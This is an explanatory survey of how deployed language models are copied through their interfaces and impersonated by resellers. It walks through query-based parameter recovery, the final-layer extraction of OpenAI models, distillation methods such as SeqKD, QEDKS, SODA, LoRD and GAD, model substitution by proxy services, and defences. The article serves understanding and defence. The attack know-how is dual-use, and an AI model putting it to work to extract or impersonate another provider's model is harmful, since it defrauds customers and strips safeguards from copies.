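# Imitation and Impersonation of Deployed AI Models: Methods, Uses and Defences

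## What it means to copy or impersonate a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that a company runs on its own computers and opens to outside users, who send it text and get text back. Most commercial ones, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are large language models. Outsiders know such a model only by its answers and its name, and people have exploited both. A competitor can collect answers in bulk and train its own model on them until that model does much of what the original does, which researchers call *model extraction* or *model stealing*. *Impersonation* is passing something off under a false name, as when a seller puts a famous model's name on a cheaper model or a fake phone app.

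### What the customer gets and what the provider keeps

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output through multiplication and addition. An eight-billion-parameter model is roughly a file of eight billion such numbers. Training finds their values from what the University of Virginia's *Terminology* describes as a very large amount of text. Many owners guard their weights because, according to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), training is expensive, the search for a good design and good settings often costs more than the final training run, and an exposed model is easier to attack. Other owners publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but a seller can still lie about which model is running.

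The model reads and writes *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a Claude token is about 3.5 English characters, so a 700-character paragraph is about 200 tokens.

Developers often take a model that has already learned to predict text (the *pretraining* stage) and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An insurer might fine-tune a general model on its old claim letters so that it writes new ones in the same style. A developer can copy another model in the same way, by fine-tuning on that model's answers.

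A customer's program reaches the model through an *API*, the interface that accepts requests from software. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes one such interface. A request contains the model's name, the conversation so far and some optional settings. One setting, the *temperature*, controls how random the output is. Another sets the number of answers to the same conversation, up to 128. The response is mostly text.

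Some interfaces give out a little more. At every step the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and picks one token. The text shows only the pick. With the right setting, OpenAI's interface can also return the probabilities of up to 20 of the likeliest candidates at each position. Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is". The text reveals that the next word was Canberra. The probabilities might add that Canberra stood at 95% and Sydney at 3%, which tells a copier how the model ranks the alternatives as well as which one it chose. OpenAI no longer offers this for some of its strongest models. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, a request with reasoning switched on must leave out the probability settings, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run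 with reasoning off.

Reasoning here means text that the model writes before its final answer, where it tries approaches and checks intermediate results. The complete text is the *reasoning trace*. It shows how the model reached an answer, which makes it attractive training material, and the large providers hide it from customers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a Claude customer receives the answer, an encrypted copy of the full trace and, on request, a summary of the reasoning written by a different model. The customer's program sends the encrypted copy back in later turns so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also passes reasoning along in encrypted form, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement in which the customer always receives an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary.

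Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI's guide to its earlier reasoning models, cites safety. Both companies bill customers for hidden reasoning as output, and OpenAI says a single response can use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

The provider keeps the weights, the training data and the full reasoning trace. The customer also cannot see which model produced an answer. The model name in a request is only text, and whoever runs the service can ignore it and use a different model.

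### Distillation, capability and fidelity

Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. For example, a company might have its large model answer a million questions, then train a small model on the questions and answers. Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI's interface has a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's own distillation product. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe the technique as legitimate and useful even in their warning about its abuse, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

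Copying a model's abilities or parameters through its interface is called *extraction* when the owner has not given permission. The usual method is distillation. The model under attack is the *target model*, and the resulting model is the *copy*, which papers also call the student or surrogate. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: writing queries, collecting the answers, and training on the pairs. The survey also uses "extraction" for recovering training data and stealing secret prompts, but those attacks do not give the attacker a working model and they raise different problems.

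How good a copy is depends on what the copier wanted from it. *Capability* is how well the copy solves tasks, and *fidelity* is how closely its answers resemble the target model's. Suppose the target gets eight questions right on a ten-question exam where each question has one right answer. A copy that gets all ten right is more capable than the target but agrees with it on only eight questions. A copy that reproduces all ten of the target's answers, including the two mistakes, has perfect fidelity but also gets only eight right.

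Jagielski and colleagues drew this distinction for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and their word for capability is accuracy. Write $M$ for the target model and $\hat{M}$ for the copy. In simplified form, their definitions are

$$\text{capability} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\hat{M}(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat{M}(x) = M(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is some range of questions, $x$ is a question from it and $y$ is the right answer. Both numbers depend on $D$. A copy can track its target closely on school mathematics and wander off on medical advice.

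The second formula is hard to apply to language models because it requires checking whether two outputs are equal. This is simple for a classifier, which returns one label. But two essays on the same subject will almost never match word for word, so anyone measuring the fidelity of a text model must first choose a measure of similarity, and the result depends on that choice.

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot make an exact copy, with the same weights in the same places, at least for the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues consider. In such a network, doubling the weights and bias that feed one neuron and halving the weights on its output leaves the answer to every possible input unchanged, so queries cannot distinguish the two versions. Zhao and colleagues also regard full recovery of the parameters as impractical for models with billions of them.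 In practice, then, a copy has its own weights and behaves like the target.

Someone who plans to sell a competing product wants a capable model and doesn't need it to reproduce the target's mistakes. Fidelity, or how closely the copy's outputs match the target's, matters more to an attacker who wants to study the target. The attacker can search a faithful copy for inputs that cause errors, with unlimited attempts and without being detected, then try those inputs on the original. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft.

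### Taking the abilities or borrowing the name

An extractor wants the target model's abilities and has no use for its name. An impersonator uses the name to charge what customers pay for a well-known model, or to gain the trust that gets an app installed or a bot admitted to a website. The target's abilities may matter little to an impersonator. In *model substitution*, for example, a seller charges for an expensive model but answers with a cheap one, which only has to be good enough that customers don't complain.

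Extraction harms the provider, which paid for the research and training. Anthropic says a competitor then gets the abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. It also sees a danger to the public, because copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. Anthropic is not neutral, since it is the injured party and cites the copying in support of export controls it already favoured. However, an experiment can settle whether safeguards survive copying.

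Copying a model does not directly harm its ordinary customers, but the defences against copying do inconvenience them. For instance, several Claude models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer, regardless of who asks or why.

Impersonation first harms the customer, who pays for one model, gets another, and usually has no way to notice. If the customer is a researcher, the harm extends beyond the customer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safety test run through an unverified service may describe a different model from the one it names, making the official model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Impersonation also harms the provider, which takes the blame when a substitute gives bad medical advice under its model's famous name.

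A copy can be a convincing impostor, because the closer its answers are to the target's, the harder it is for customers to tell the two apart. But either attack can happen without the other. Most impersonators can use any cheap model, and a lab can openly sell a copy under its own brand.

### The reseller in the middle

Extraction and impersonation overlap in the resale of model access. A *proxy service* passes its customers' requests to a model through its own accounts. People use one because the provider does not sell in their country or because the proxy is cheaper. In the Chinese grey market, these services are called *transfer stations*. A *shadow API* is an unofficial service advertised as giving access to a named commercial model, whether or not it does.

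The operator of a proxy sees every request and answer, while the provider sees only the reseller's accounts and the customer sees only text labelled with a model's name. The operator can therefore deceive both. It can mix a lab's extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers, which Anthropic says happened to Claude. It can also answer customers from a cheaper model and keep the difference, and doing so for only some requests lowers the risk of being caught. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, points out that no single response reveals this partial substitution.

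According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), labs also bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. The source is an aggregator's summary of a news story about an Anthropic disclosure, so the claim deserves some caution. If the claim is right, honest customers of a proxy have been supplying training data without knowing it.

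Neither Anthropic nor Zhang and colleagues identify a service that both supplies access for extraction and substitutes models. That some services do both is a fairly safe inference from how the business works. A lab that extracts through a dishonest reseller may, like any other customer, be served a much weaker model, and end up training its copy on that model's answers.

A lab can also carry out both attacks at once. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly redirected requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own systems, according to *Anthropic*, a news item in the Russian business magazine *Profil* (Гордеев, 2026). If the labs also kept those answers for training, they used the same requests to extract from Claude and to deceive their own users.

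### What a defender can inspect

A provider, a customer and an app store each see a different part of how a deployed model is copied or impersonated, and what each can do about it depends on what it can see.

1. Accounts and requests. The provider knows who pays, from which network addresses, at what times and with what prompts. One request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary. Tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. Resellers blur the picture, because the account belongs to the reseller and the people behind it are invisible. OpenAI lets an application attach an identifier for each of its end users, but the application fills it in, and a dishonest one can make it up.

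2. Answers. The provider decides what leaves the building. It can withhold the reasoning trace, alter the text so that a copy learns less from it, or add a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find later. Since the provider often cannot tell copiers from honest customers, the honest ones tend to get the altered answers too.

3. Suspect models. Once somebody releases a model that looks like a copy, the provider can question it. A *fingerprint* is a set of responses or habits that distinguishes one model from others, and a *lineage test* asks whether a suspect model derives from a particular target. Both come too late to prevent the copying, and both need some access to the suspect.

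4. Endpoints. An endpoint is the address to which a customer's program sends its requests, and it is the one thing on this list that a customer can test alone. The obvious test is to put the same question to the suspect endpoint and the official one and compare. It fails, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions; Anthropic warns that this happens even at temperature zero. Honest companies that host the same published model also run it in different configurations, so a difference in the answers may be innocent. *Attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by the hardware about which software or model it is running, would remove much of the guesswork, provided that the operator agrees to supply it.

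5. Claimed identities. An app, a downloadable model file or a bot arrives with a name, and perhaps with a publisher or a digital signature. An app store or the owner of a website can check that claim against the real owner of the name without reading a word of what the model writes.

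## How a copy is trained from a model's answers

An outsider can copy the simplest deployed models exactly by sending a few dozen queries and using school algebra to solve for the parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others were launching services that host customers' prediction models. Their method does not scale to large language models, so people copy those by training another model on their answers.

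### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an email is spam. It takes $d$ numbers that describe the case, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b.$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ is the list of weights, and $w\cdot x$ is the sum of their products. An attacker who sends $x$ and gets $p$ back knows everything in the right-hand equation except $w$ and $b$. Each query gives one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough to find them, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

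Take a model with two inputs, $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

| Query | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

Subtracting $b$ gives $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$, and the attacker has the whole model.

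Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public data and then extracted them this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attack costs the same however much data the owner paid to train on. It also worked on small neural networks. One with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries before the copy matched it on more than 99.9% of inputs. Extraction still worked when the model returned only the predicted category, without a probability, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

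The small network took five queries per parameter. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter language model would take 40 billion queries, and there are bigger obstacles. To know what form the equations take, an attacker has to know the model's architecture, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out. Companies often keep the architecture secret. The equations of a neural network also have no direct solution, so a program has to guess the parameters and improve the guess step by step, and it can get stuck on values that fit imperfectly.

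Researchers later found better attacks on neural networks, some of which change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. This does not work on text, because text is made of discrete tokens and cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* as one of five reasons why exact methods fail on commercial language models. The others are the models' size, the rounding of their outputs, and two features of their internal design that the attacks cannot handle.

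One theoretical result is a partial exception. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that provably learns any language model whose output probabilities have a certain simple structure. This class includes hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between a limited number of hidden states. Liu and Moitra chose the class because it is mathematically tractable, so their result does not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

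### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues recovered a piece of several OpenAI models exactly. A language model's last layer turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores are $z = W g(x)$, where $W$ is the layer's table of weights and $g(x)$ is the list of internal numbers that the rest of the model computes from the text $x$. The vocabulary is far larger than $h$. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is usually a few thousand.

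An attacker can use this mismatch to recover the layer. If $h$ were 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists, and an attacker who had seen two answers could build the third from them. With a real model, the attacker collects score lists for random prompts until new lists can be built from the earlier ones. The number collected before that point is $h$. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose $h$ is known to be 2,048, the method returned 2,047. The same calculation also yields $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ table of numbers that mixes its columns.

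OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a feature called logit bias. By raising each token's score in turn, the researchers could bring it into the top five and work out its original score from the probability returned.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, extracted the complete final layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. It also revealed their internal widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which had not been public. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the widths, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not carry out that attack.

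This layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered.

After hearing of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not describe the changes in detail. One of their suggestions was to refuse requests that combine logit bias with probabilities, since the attack costs ten times as much without that combination. Removing logit bias altogether would be safer, but honest customers use it, for example to force output into a fixed format.

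### Building the training set

*JudgeStealer* (2026) calls recovering a model's weights or design *component extraction* and copying its behaviour *functionality extraction*. A copier who wants a working language model has to use functionality extraction. Zhao and colleagues divide the process into three steps, and it helps to add a fourth, cleaning the answers before training, because many of them can be useless.

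**Choosing the questions.** Many copiers start from existing questions. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) drew 200,000 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) used SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage that contains the answer.

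A question is worth asking only if the answer teaches the copy something it needs. *Let Them Steal* (2026) calls knowledge *task-critical* if training on it clearly improves a model at the intended tasks, and *low-transferability* if training on it makes little or no difference. The same knowledge can be either, depending on the task. Grammar, for example, is essential for a copy that will correct people's grammar but does little for one that will answer medical questions. A copier who knows the subject can ask about task-critical knowledge directly, while one who doesn't can use the target model's answers to choose the next questions. Some of the methods described below automate that choice.

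**Collecting the answers.** A program sends each question to the target model, usually only once, and saves the reply. In principle this loses information, because the model gives some probability to every possible answer and a perfect imitation would match all of those probabilities. But nobody can list every possible answer. Kim and Rush faced this problem in 2016 when they developed *sequence-level knowledge distillation*, or SeqKD, for machine translation. According to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they replaced the whole range of answers with the one that a search picked as most likely. A customer of a commercial model can't run that search, but can get something close by setting the temperature to zero, if the provider allows it.

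Birch and colleagues put their 100,000 questions to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo in 48 hours for $50. They estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600.

To make the replies easy to process, the researchers asked for each one in a fixed format, with the exact answer, the sentence it came from, and an option to indicate uncertainty. Of those 100,000 queries, 16,665 failed or returned malformed replies. The researchers used 76,130 of the remaining examples for training and 7,205 for testing.

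A program can discard broken replies, but it will let through fluent answers that are wrong, and the copy then learns those errors. This suits an attacker who wants fidelity, but one who wants capability has to check the answers another way, for instance by running the code that the target wrote.

### The training step

The copy usually begins as an existing open model, which the copier fine-tunes on the cleaned pairs of questions and answers. Training reduces a number called the *loss*, which measures how surprising the copy finds the target's answers. For one pair it is

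$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In this formula:

- $x$ is the question.
- $y$ is the target's answer, which is $T$ tokens long, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$.
- $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before position $t$.
- $\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters, the only thing that training changes.
- $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the copy gives to the target's next token, after reading the question and the target's answer up to that point.

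The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. Suppose the target's answer has three tokens and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The training program calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts each one slightly to lower it. After many such steps on many pairs, the probabilities might rise to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, which would reduce the loss to 0.17. The loss leaves out the question's tokens because the copy only has to learn how to answer.

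If the interface also returned the target's probabilities, the copier could train on those. The loss would then have a term for every candidate token, weighted by the probability the target gave it. When the copier has only the text, the loss is computed as if the target had given probability 1 to each token it wrote.

### Learning only from the target's answers

SeqKD, the simplest method, consists only of training on complete answers with the loss above, so the copy picks up the target's wording, layout and tone along with its facts. The other methods remove part of this procedure or add to it.

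Model Leeching, the method of Birch and colleagues, keeps only the parsed answer from each response and discards the prose around it. In their experiment, the copy was RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from before the era of chatbots, and it gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT in 73% of cases. Parsed answers are all an attacker needs to copy a narrow task with short answers, but they leave out the prose a copy would need to learn to write like the target.

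Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, changed how the copier chooses questions. Their method, which other researchers call QEDKS, is designed for an attacker who wants to copy a model's knowledge of a specialist field but doesn't know the field. The attacker starts with a few general prompts and picks out the technical terms in the replies. For each term, the attacker asks what it is, what types there are, what it does, and what larger thing it belongs to. For anaphylaxis, for example, the attacker asks what anaphylaxis is and what types there are.

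From then on the answers steer the questions. When an answer covers several topics at once, the program splits it and asks about each part separately. When the copy's answer to a question differs too much from the target's, the program asks the target to explain the mistake. To decide what to ask next, it looks for the question that the copy finds hardest, measured by the *perplexity* of the copy's own answer. Perplexity is the loss per token turned back into an ordinary number:

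$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

A model that gives every token of its answer a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1. If it gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its perplexity is 1.41. At regular intervals the program also groups recent answers by topic and sends questions about the topic it has covered least.

QEDKS uses an answer twice, as training text and as a guide to what else the target knows. Its weak point is its measure of difficulty, perplexity, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is only a rough sign of what the copy doesn't know. If the copy is confidently wrong about a question, its perplexity will be low and the program will leave that question for last. *MapSteal* (2026) also generates new questions from earlier answers, but chooses between them differently. It starts from a fixed set of root questions and keeps a queue of follow-ups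 for each. A fairness rule then repeatedly selects a root, and the program takes the oldest follow-up from that root's queue, until the budget runs out.

### Learning from the copy's own attempts

All of these methods train the copy only on text that the target wrote. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. The copy is shown only good answers, so it never learns what to avoid. It is also trained only to continue the target's text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can therefore lead to text unlike any training example, and errors build up in long answers.

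Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in copies trained with SeqKD. These copies shared more short word sequences with the target than copies trained with the researchers' own method, but an AI grader gave them lower marks. Plain imitation apparently reproduces a model's phrases more readily than the quality of its answers.

**SODA** addresses this with pairs of answers. Before any training, the copier has the untrained copy answer every question too. Each pair then consists of the target's answer, $y^+$, which the copy should prefer, and its own original answer, $y^-$, which it should move away from. After a short warm-up of plain imitation, training minimises

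$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_w(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_w(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_w$ is the copy after the warm-up, $\beta$ controls how far the copy may drift from that point, and $\sigma$ is the function from the logistic regression that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the target's answer becomes more likely than it was after the warm-up, or when the copy's old answer becomes less likely. This general technique is called *direct preference optimization*, and developers normally use it with pairs of answers that people have ranked. SODA needs no ranking because it always treats the target's answer as the better one.

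Here the copy learns from how the target's answers differ from its own. Chen and colleagues tested whether the rejected answers need to be the copy's own by replacing them with another small model's answers or with deliberately bad ones. The resulting copies scored about one to two points lower on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o. They argue that a copy learns little from avoiding mistakes it would never have made. Using fresh answers from the half-trained copy also worked less well than using its original ones, probably because the fresh answers were no longer clearly worse than the target's.

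According to the paper, the method is likely to weaken for copies of around 72 billion parameters or more, because their own answers may rival the target's. The same problem can presumably arise when a small copy answers an easy question, since training would push it away from an answer that was already right.

*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces **LoRD**, which also contrasts answers but does not assume that the copy's attempts are bad. The copy writes two answers to the same question, and the program treats the one that has become more likely as the copy trained towards the target's answer as the better attempt. Suppose the target recommends rest and fluids for a cold, while one of the copy's answers recommends rest and the other antibiotics. Training towards the target's answer should make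 the first more likely and the second less likely. The program then rewards the copy for preferring the first, without sending either answer to the target. If neither attempt is good enough, the program uses the target's own answer in place of the better one. A second term in the loss compares the target's answer with the worse attempt, which stops the copy from simply reinforcing its existing tendencies.

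Liang and colleagues argue that LoRD needs far fewer queries because the copy explores possible answers itself, so the copier does not have to request them all. However, their calculation is about covering the entire space of texts, and even with LoRD the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible questions of ten tokens. No real copier sends anywhere near that many queries, so the calculation is weak evidence that LoRD saves queries in practice. They also argue that LoRD and plain imitation would reach the same result given enough samples. If so, the choice of method matters because copiers have limited budgets.

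**GAD**, short for *generative adversarial distillation*, is the method of Ye and colleagues. It trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the target's answers from the copy's. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, and

$$\Pr(\text{the target wrote } y \text{ and the copy wrote } \hat{y}) = \sigma\big(D(y)-D(\hat{y})\big).$$

For example, if the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the discriminator gives an 82% probability that the higher-scoring one is the target's. The score of the copy's answer then serves as a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so the copy gradually learns to write answers that the discriminator classifies as the target's. The discriminator also keeps training, and has to detect subtler differences as the copy improves.

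The copier pays the target for one answer per question and can then score any number of the copy's new attempts without querying the target again. No other method described so far gets this much feedback from a single answer. A small copy can't do everything a large target does, and GAD also handles this limit differently from plain imitation. Ye and colleagues illustrated the difference with a toy target that picks digits from 0 to 9 and favours several separate groups of them. The copy could only produce a single bell curve. Plain imitation spread the curve over all the digits, including ones the target rarely picks, while GAD concentrated it on a group that the copy could match well.

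Adversarial training requires a second model, the discriminator, and a delicate balance between it and the copy. If the discriminator can too easily tell the copy's answers from the original's, the copy gets no useful signal about how to improve, so both need a warm-up. Chen and colleagues put the training time for a seven-billion-parameter copy at about 40 hours with GAD and four with SODA, on the same eight processors.

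Each of these papers reports that its own method beats plain imitation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared methods under equal conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* and found none that was best on every measure. Two of their versions differ from the originals. Their SODA takes the rejected answers from a copy that has already been trained by imitation, and their QEDKS does not use perplexity to choose questions.

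### The target model as grader

A copier can also ask the target to mark answers instead of writing them. The copy writes several answers to a question, the target scores each one, and the scores become the reward. Liang and colleagues give the usual form of the goal:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat{y})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{init}}\big).$$

$R(x,\hat{y})$ is the score for the copy's answer $\hat{y}$ to question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions and answers. KL measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, a model trained only to raise its score can learn to write strange text that scores well.

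Suppose the copy writes four answers and the target scores them 3, 7, 8 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 6. One common version of reinforcement learning makes the answers that scored 7 and 8 more likely and the answer that scored 3 less likely, and leaves the answer that scored 6 about as likely as before. This training uses the target's scores but no answers written by the target.

A score contains much less information than a written answer. A whole number from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while an essay can show the copy hundreds of word choices. But the score rates the copy's own work, including approaches that the target would not have taken, whereas imitation trains the copy to write what the target writes. A copy trained on scores could in principle come to write better answers than the target does, provided that the target can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can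 produce one.

The target's answers can also provide criteria for marking the copy's answers. *TAD* (2026), a paper about training robot controllers from another controller's recorded movements, describes a language-model method called ROPD. ROPD compares the target's answers with the copy's, uses the differences to derive a list of marking criteria for each question, and scores the copy's later answers by that list.

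Grading takes many more queries than collecting answers. Ye and colleagues trained against their discriminator for two passes over 200,000 questions. With eight attempts per question, the number Liu and colleagues used in their version, that makes 3.2 million answers to score. The discriminator ran on the researchers' own machines. If they had used a commercial model instead, the copier would have had to pay for it to grade every answer.

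An obvious way to save money is to buy fewer scores and train a private grader to predict the rest. Ye and colleagues tried something close to this when they froze their discriminator and trained a copy against it. After about 300 steps, the copy was exploiting a weakness in the discriminator, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the target's. A private grader therefore needs either fresh scores as the copy changes or enough accuracy that the copy can't easily exploit it. This makes a strong model's judgement worth copying in its own right, and *JudgeStealer* aims to extract it.

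## What a copy learns and what it leaves behind

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that these copies had learned its style and not much else. Several groups had reported in early 2023 that such copies were nearly as good as the original, which would mean that anyone could match a commercial model for the price of some fine-tuning. The developers of one copy, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Copiers have since got far more out of training on reasoning traces, though mainly in mathematics and programming.

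### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online. They took about 50,000 examples from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material, using plain imitation.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. More conversations didn't help. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which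 ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The last row shows a narrow copy. The researchers showed ChatGPT sample trivia questions and had it write thousands more in the same form, with answers. Training the larger model on this small dataset closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT, while training it on the much bigger collection of general conversations made it worse.

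The copies imitated ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. That is close to the ceiling, since a second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first 83% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explain the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the copy's explanation is completely wrong.

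Crowd workers without expert knowledge easily miss such errors. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, showed the same trends as the human raters. Anyone who assesses a copy by reading its answers, or by having another chatbot read them, may therefore overrate it.

### Why style is cheap and knowledge is not

A style consists of a few habits that appear in nearly every answer, so training a copy on a hundred thousand ChatGPT answers gives it nearly as many examples of ChatGPT's tone. The same answers might mention the date of a particular treaty once or never, and learning one treaty's date doesn't help the copy learn another's.

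Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, from far more text than any copier collects. Gudibande and colleagues estimate that the difference is about a thousandfold, and they argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Training a copy to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining can even teach it to guess confidently.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concluded that a better starting model improves a copy far more than additional answers from the target model do. The paper says this result might not last, because its experiments used simple ways of collecting data and only plain imitation, and none had the target model grade the copy's attempts.

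### What reasoning traces added

Most chatbots of early 2023 answered without long reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and published its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes six smaller models that the company distilled from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. This was legitimate distillation, because DeepSeek owned R1.

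The table gives percentage scores on a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
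| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

An earlier 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for mathematics scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, which gives a rough idea of the score before distillation. The distilled model of that size scored 55.5%. Some of the difference comes from the newer starting model, but hardly all of it.

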